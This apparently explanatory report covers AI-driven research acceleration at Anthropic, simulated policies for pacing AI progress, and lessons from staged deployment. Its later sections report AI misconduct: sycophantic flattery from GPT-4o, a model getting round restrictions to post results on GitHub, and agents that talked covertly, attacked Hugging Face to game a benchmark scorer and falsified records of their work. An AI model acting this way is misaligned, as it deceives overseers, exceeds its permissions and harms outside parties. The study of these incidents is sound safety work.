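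If this is right, a shortage of compute for experiments limits research less severely than some growth models assume. In the pessimistic case, with σ at ½, extra labour can at most double research effort. But if AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software has to be improving at 2.05 to 2.4 times its old rate, depending on how much of past progress came from software. That is only slightly above the limit of 2, and the lower estimate of 1.4 would fit within it. METR's result therefore makes a severe bottleneck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

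### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for a future model. Readers can partly check the calculation on the index, but they have to trust METR on the 80% because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for that figure.

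The redacted evidence was mixed. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed on some points. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

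Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This assessment therefore doesn't show whether the company is using its lead to work on safety.

Brinsa's comparison of the private and public versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from August, gives some idea of how much a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that it might plausibly have passed two already. One of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. The public wording was consistent with this, but few readers would have guessed how close the number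 was to two.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. On Cotra's reading, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI doing AI research is a plausible reason for the speedup. Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

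### Code, surveys and a randomised trial

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic than METR's. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

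A 45-fold increase in code came with perhaps twice the progress. Both figures can be right, because engineers who can produce code with very little effort will write tools, tests and one-off experiments that were not worth the time before, and most of these will be less useful than the code they would have written anyway. People also still have to decide what to try and wait for the results of large training runs.

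In the spring, Anthropic's staff also estimated that Claude Mythos, a new and larger model, made them about four times as productive. By November, Cotra writes, the informal estimate was about twelve times. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the spring claim, taken literally, means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

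People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 programmers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

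Those programmers used the models of early 2025, and the slowdown did not last. In data that METR (2026) reported in February, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study. The first trial is still useful because it found a gap of about forty percentage points between how much experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up and the measured effect.

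METR (2026) raised this problem in May in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that its model could not automate research. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and such answers are often unreliable. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Self-reports may therefore understate what AI can do as well as overstate it. METR agreed that the risk was low, but for other reasons.

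The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is weak support for either, because her calculation would have fitted almost any figure from fourfold upwards. The index is better evidence than the surveys because it measures what the finished models can do rather than what their makers believe about their own productivity.

### A forecast of automated research in 2027

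The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responded to METR within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the group's forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. They use the term for AI that is good enough, roughly, that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

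They first separated AI's contribution from the rest and put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. Taking 80% of the increase on Anthropic's index gives a similar figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). This speedup was about five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their forecasting model with the most aggressive assumptions had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

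They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
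| Run the full model, but keep only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method tries many combinations of assumptions and discards those that don't produce a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. The remaining combinations tend to have AI with better research judgement, and in the model, faster research can also produce still better AI. When the forecasters also required only a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

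The five methods mostly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because four of them extend data from Anthropic or its staff. The fifth uses METR's estimate to choose which runs to keep, so an error in that estimate would carry over into the result. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so that result would not have been very surprising.

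Projections from Anthropic's automation figures also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude's share of the work rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies often spread, reaches 99% around June 2027. Neither projection accounts for the chance that the last tasks are much harder than the first, in which case Claude's share would level off well before 100%.

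The group says its modelling may contain errors and its explanation of why the earlier model went wrong is highly preliminary, but it thinks such errors are very unlikely to change the broad conclusion. That seems too confident, because the forecast's main new input could be 1.3 or 3, according to METR.

### The sceptical reading

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued in September that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who predicted early on that the cost of solar power and batteries would fall. The economics writer Noah Smith, who had debated the subject with him at length, published the essay on his blog because he wanted the sceptic's case in print when so many people in AI expect self-improving systems to lead to a sudden takeoff.

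Naam wrote six weeks before METR's assessment, when outsiders could see only the models that companies had released. Mowshowitz, who thinks progress is clearly accelerating, concedes that the released models alone would support a milder conclusion, that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Such a jump can come from an unusually large model or a change in training that nobody can repeat every few months, and progress might then continue at the old rate from a higher level.

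Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the single step much harder to see and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found that training compute did not grow faster, which is evidence against Anthropic having simply built something bigger. A sceptic can still object that only Anthropic and METR have seen the scores for those models. Several weaknesses that METR lists also support the sceptic. The historical rate may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's models are close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, so their scores are a poor guide to further gains.

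The benchmarks also mostly cover "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. AI companies can train on such tasks very efficiently, so scores could rise twice as fast while AI's ability to run a research programme or a business improves at about the same rate as before. METR calls the link between the benchmarks and wider abilities uncertain. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's later tests of public models found rapid improvement in skills that matter for AI research, but that those skills are getting harder to measure.

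Revenue is a way to test for acceleration without relying on benchmarks, since customers pay for what they find useful. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies he counts grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Combined growth can speed up like this even if neither main company grows faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rises towards Anthropic's. METR avoids this problem by comparing one company with its own past.

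Smith has since come to doubt that the debate deserves so much attention, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he suggests that it may be the wrong way to frame AI safety. He has a point, since AI well short of superintelligence can do harm. But a policy such as OpenAI's relies on people having time to react, so whether it can work still depends on the length of takeoff.

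### A doubled pace and the length of takeoff

A twofold speedup is compatible with both a gradual takeoff and a fast one. The difference depends on what the pace does next. Suppose superintelligence needs ten more years of progress at the rate of 2024 and 2025, and progress is now twice as fast:

| What happens to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old rate | 10 years |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
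| It doubles every year | 2 years 2 months |
| It doubles every six months | 18 months |
| It doubles every three months | Just under 12 months |

The ten-year distance is a made-up figure, and a smaller one would shorten the time in every row. METR's comparison of two periods can't be used to distinguish these cases, because a single doubling is consistent with both a one-time rise and the start of a steep curve. Cotra considers compounding a reasonable default because better AI should speed up researchers further. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. This would require each gain in capability to speed up research enough to offset harder problems and slow experiments.

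Most definitions also say takeoff starts at AGI, and by those definitions it has not begun, because AI still can't do the central parts of Anthropic's research alone. Claude's 26% covers one kind of work at one company that is exceptionally good at using AI, so it doesn't prove that the world has passed even Davidson's earlier starting point of 20%.

Anthropic has accelerated without faster growth in training compute, so the speedup did not come from the kind of overhang Altman hoped to use up early. This may be the most important finding for his argument.

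A gradual takeoff helps only if people notice how fast it is going. METR's fieldwork took eleven weeks, and the results came out a week later. That delay matters little if the pace holds steady at twofold, but if the pace were doubling every three months, it would almost have doubled again between the start of the study and its publication.

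## How much time a delay would buy, in simulations

The AI Futures Project's forecast of automated research in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group has also estimated how much time several kinds of delay would gain, and its estimates range from two or three days to about a year. The time gained depends more on what the delay stops than on how long it lasts.

### How a delay enters the model

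The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company as it improves its software. The main inputs are the company's compute, its human staff and the abilities of its AI. The simulation repeats a loop:

1. Staff and AI run experiments on the company's chips and find better methods.
2. The company uses those methods, and more compute, to train a more capable AI.
3. The new AI writes code faster and has better "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.
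4. Research speeds up, although each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

Since the summer of 2026, the simulation has also accounted for training time, because a better algorithm has no effect until the company trains a model with it.

The two most important milestones here are the superhuman AI researcher from the group's 2027 forecast and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which could do nearly every office job. Superintelligence comes later, and the group defines it as AI that outperforms the best people by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. The simulation mainly tracks AI research, and the group says the way it converts research skill to general ability is very rough.

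Each kind of delay interrupts the loop at a different point. If the company postpones a large training run, its researchers keep finding better methods but have to wait for the model that uses them. Under a waiting period, the company trains new models as usual but can't use them for capabilities research until they are, say, 60 days old. A cap on research compute leaves fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

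Lifland used the model to test measures like those Anthropic had just announced or proposed. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model and measured the delay to superintelligence. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a rule that would cap capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027.

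| Policy | What arrives later | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that beats top experts | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
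| 60–90 day waiting period | AI that beats top experts | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the 60–90 day period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he calls generous. He thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

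### Why research hardly slows at first

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much time a 14-day wait for each generation of models would buy if all progress stopped during the wait. With six generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return, the delay would total 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, meant this as an optimistic figure. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half of that, because staff keep working during each wait with the newest model that has finished its own wait, and that model is only slightly behind the new one.

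A rough calculation shows that using a 60-day-old model would slow research only slightly at first. Leading models have recently gained about 15 units a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the older model would be about 2.5 units behind. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of about 9% per unit, so they would be about a fifth less productive with the older model. If labour and compute matter equally, research would slow by only a tenth. But if AI were improving ten times as fast, the older model would be 25 units behind, and research would run at about a third of the speed that the newest model would allow.

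The same wait therefore slows research more as takeoff speeds up. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before. Without a wait, the following models take 60 days, 30 days, 15 days and so on. A 60-day wait changes the dates like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day finished, no wait | 120 | 180 | 210 | 225 | 232.5 |
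| Day finished, 60-day wait | 120 | 210 | 270 | 300 | 330 |
| Days lost | 0 | 30 | 60 | 75 | 97.5 |

Model 2 takes 90 days instead of 60 because the company spends the first 60 days working at half speed with the older AI. Later models are delayed further because each one also starts late. A similar effect probably explains why, in Lifland's results, AI that beats top experts is delayed about twice as long as the superhuman AI researcher.

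### A brake that would not have worked in 2023

A waiting period would have barely slowed AI progress in 2023, because AI did so little AI research then that a company would have lost hardly any time by continuing to use its previous model. Slowing progress would have required stopping training runs or the research itself, and a ban on training runs is the kind of pause most likely to leave an overhang.

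In Lifland's estimates, a rule requiring a 60–90 day wait adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months between the superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts. This supports OpenAI's plan to slow down near the end, but it weakens the reason for hurrying until then. Altman wanted an early start partly because he expected it to make takeoff slower. If a rule can slow takeoff directly, without AGI coming early, people don't have to give up time before AGI to get the same result.

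Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" and hopes it would provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not. In their simulations, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days long, and by 2.1 days if it is 60. Gaining a year would require a wait of about six months, or longer if the ratio keeps falling as the wait grows. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the rule could in principle become that strict.

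### What each method stores up for later

The six-week pretraining delay comes closest to the pause that OpenAI's supporters warned about. Researchers keep working during the delay, so the company starts its training run with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier. Methods that researchers have found but not yet built into a model are called an algorithmic overhang. In the simulation, the company uses this overhang to recover about 95% of the lost time. This is evidence that a company would almost fully catch up after a short delay that stops only training, but a simulation is weaker evidence than a real case. Developers would recover less if they learn from each large run how to do the next, as AI Impacts suggests.

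During a waiting period, the company keeps all its chips running and continues training, but it can't yet use the new models for research. Under a 60-day rule, the models held back never represent more than 60 days of progress, and the company gains access to each one when its wait ends.

Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out such a rule in detail. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training. They would send an auditor a hash of each version, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang considered also stopping training of the next version but decided against it, partly because that would create an algorithmic overhang. Stopping training would also give developers a reason to save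 fewer versions for testing.

The longer companies must wait to use new models, the more progress they would gain at once if the wait suddenly ended. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. But if a government repealed the rule overnight, companies' researchers would gain nine months of AI progress in one step, probably during takeoff, when that might be an enormous improvement.

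Under a cap on research compute, companies accumulate chips that they can't use for capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, companies use 64% of their compute for this research before the cap, so a 15% limit immediately cuts the chips available for it by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to its old level in about a year, even under the cap, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of the delay. If the cap ended suddenly, the company could multiply its research compute by 4.3 as fast as it could move chips back from serving customers. It would have fewer new methods to use on those chips than after a ban on training, because its researchers would have run fewer experiments during the cap.

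Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they could easily change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap would slow research immediately and the waiting period would keep limiting the feedback loop later.

To check that companies obey a cap, Larsen and Dean propose that they log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Developers could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labelling capabilities work as safety research. Larsen and Dean think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rule. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap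 could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

Other rules would require a company to convince outside auditors, before using a model, that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much time this would gain, because that depends on what the auditors accept. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues consider a limit on risk ideal in the long run, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. Their example is a maximum of 1% existential risk a month, which would add up to about 11% over a year, so a company could comply and still be very dangerous.

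Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure may approve models on weak evidence. Rules that block only the use of a model also let research continue. Companies would keep finding better algorithms, which they could use as soon as an auditor approved a model. Thieves could steal those algorithms even if no model were ever approved.

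Rules about public release have almost no effect on the loop. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against them unless developers also delay development and internal deployment. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for more than four months. A company can use the model for research throughout such a delay, and the public sees all the progress at once when it is released.

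Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, after which progress resumes from a worse position, from pacing, which spreads progress out. Under this distinction, a research cap with a fixed expiry date would act much like a pause.

### How much depends on one model

The estimates for waiting periods all come from the same model, so Gould and Bostock's result is a check on Lifland's calculation but not on the assumptions behind it. Those assumptions have a mixed record. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because it had changed how the model treated AI's help with research. Eleven months later, it moved its forecasts sharply earlier again because of METR's findings at Anthropic. The group says only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo,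 who helped make the model, wrote in 2025 that he didn't trust it very much on dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

Some of these errors affect estimates of delays less than estimates of dates. Modellers estimate a delay by comparing two runs that differ only in whether the policy applies. If an error makes the dates in both runs a year too early, the difference between them doesn't change.

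The delay from a waiting period depends on how much AI speeds up research. In the simple example above, a 60-day wait delays Model 2 by 30 days because each new model doubles the pace of research. If a new model made research only 1.1 times as fast, the delay would be about 5 days, and if it made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 54 days (provided the company still needed at least 60 days to build the next model). So a wait causes the longest delay when takeoff is fastest. If the AI Futures Project has overestimated the feedback loop, its figures for waiting periods are probably too high, but people would also need the extra time less.

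A waiting period leaves the company with older, less able AI researchers but just as many chips. If research depends mainly on large experiments, the older AI will do nearly as well and the wait will gain little time. A cap cuts both the compute for experiments and the number of AI researchers, so it should work whether labour or compute is the bottleneck. This is a better reason to combine the two rules than any of the simulated figures.

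In Bodkin's adaptation of the AI Futures Project's model, AI that beats top experts arrived 20 months later when AI learned a single research skill more slowly. That is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60–90 day wait. Uncertainty about one human-like skill is therefore larger than the effect of the policy, so nobody will be able to tell from the date of AGI alone whether a waiting period worked.

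The figures also depend on the rule having no gaps. Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", whereas Lifland simulated a wait for every small improvement. Under Amodei's version, a company could give its own researchers a series of upgrades, each too small to trigger the rule. Wang's version deals with this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains add up until the rule applies. In the other direction, the 2025 description of the simulation model leaves out AI's work on designing and making chips. Lifland thought this omission made takeoff look too slow. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years, and he raised it to 60%.

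Months gained are also an imperfect measure of safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to each dangerous level of AI for longer. Taking it from customers allows more safety work without delaying new capabilities. In the model, moving customers' compute to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research.

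On those assumptions, a company could get most of the benefit without a delay. The assumptions include a limit on how much service customers can lose and a deadline for every new capability, so the comparison doesn't cover the many-year slowdown that Lifland thinks is necessary.

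## What releasing AI systems in steps has taught developers

A slower takeoff is useful only if people learn from the extra time. OpenAI's main plan for learning is iterative deployment, its policy of releasing stronger systems in steps. Public use has exposed faults that tests missed. But the most serious failure OpenAI has found so far happened inside the company in July 2026 and mainly involved a model that the public could not use.

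For a single model, the procedure looks roughly like this:

1. The developer tests the model before outsiders can use it.
2. A small group gets access, often with extra safeguards.
3. The developer monitors what the model does and what people do with it.
4. It corrects the faults that turn up, or withdraws the model.
5. It widens access, keeps watching, and turns the faults it found into tests for later models.

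OpenAI planned to release Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, in steps. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would get full access to those abilities first. OpenAI would watch how the model performed with them and widen access once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without helping attackers too much.

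Testing before release can't replace the later steps, partly because tests are small. If a developer tries a model in 10,000 conversations and never sees a certain fault, it can be about 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than three conversations per 10,000. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, up to 150,000 conversations a week could still show the fault. This estimate also assumes that the testers would recognise the fault and that real users behave as the testers did.

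### From GPT-2 to the 2025 statement

OpenAI's first staged release was the language model GPT-2, in 2019. It could write fairly fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it maliciously. The company published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

By 2023, release in steps had become a general policy. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience. It also said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

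In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a fuller explanation. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. If a leap is coming, all developers can do is practise for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now gave this as the reason for its handling of GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

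Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, Fortune (2025) reported. Brundage had worked on the GPT-2 release and considered it entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since holding back the larger versions was one of the steps. He also thought the new statement made OpenAI more inclined to release a model unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

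The disagreement over staged release is about what to do when the evidence of harm is weak. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019. If developers wait for proof of harm before choosing a limited release, they will skip that stage for the systems they know least about.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, between its launch in May 2024 and the following spring. To make each update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

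The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of customers' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a new reward signal. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

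| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI therefore had good trial results and a few uneasy experts, and it went ahead with the release. The trial had the same blind spot as the training. OpenAI had just started training on thumbs-up ratings and also measured them in such trials, so a model that had learned to please people would score well.

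According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea they put to it, and it sometimes supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

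The GPT‑4o update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

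Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on indirect or qualitative evidence alone. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

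Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite how quickly OpenAI found and reversed the fault. But the episode is weaker evidence that public release was necessary, because some of the testers had already noticed something. A longer trial in which someone read the conversations instead of counting the ratings might have been enough. OpenAI did learn how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which a small trial could easily have missed. It had seen much less of this a year earlier.

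### What developers have learned from misuse

Once a model is public, developers can observe what criminals do with it, which testers have to guess before release. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on how concerning its use of AI was.

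An attacker's technical skill and range of techniques, which security teams usually use to judge attackers, correlated only weakly with risk (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The best single warning sign was using AI to move from one computer to another inside a network the attacker had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts did this, and their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. Anthropic changed its detection systems to look for the kinds of activity associated with high scores.

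The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they knew a lot about, and they could not study attackers Anthropic failed to notice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that individuals with stolen access to AI were running campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A Russian espionage group had automated much of its work, including repairing its malware whenever security products detected it. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable families of models. Anthropic attributes this to their stronger safeguards. But fewer people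 could use Mythos, which would also have reduced misuse, and the figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

A developer sees only the part of a malicious operation that passes through its own models. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the main lesson from two years of reports on misuse is that people combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of the work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre. Much of what the centre published was original work by local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Closing the campaign's ChatGPT accounts therefore removed only one of the tools it used.

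These reports are good evidence that developers learn about their adversaries by releasing systems, but much weaker evidence that what they learn makes people safer, because neither company publishes figures on whether misuse fell after it changed its safeguards.

### Faults that appeared in internal use

A company's own staff usually get a new model first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when its staff tried a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

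Earlier models had generally stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. After about an hour, the model found a way around its restrictions and posted its results on GitHub.

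OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt the work. It then restored access for a limited number of staff.

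This is iterative deployment working as OpenAI intended, on a small scale and with little harm. There is less evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But it had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind, so the rerun is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

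On 20 July 2026, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The statement was about staff use of one model. It did not cover an evaluation about a week earlier in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation.

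METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's employees didn't know about the attack for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

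Nobody had asked the agents to attack anything outside the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws the benchmark's makers hadn't noticed, and these agents looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

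METR also found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own work. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale. This is a problem for any policy that relies on monitoring, because the people who monitor AI depend heavily on these records.

The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

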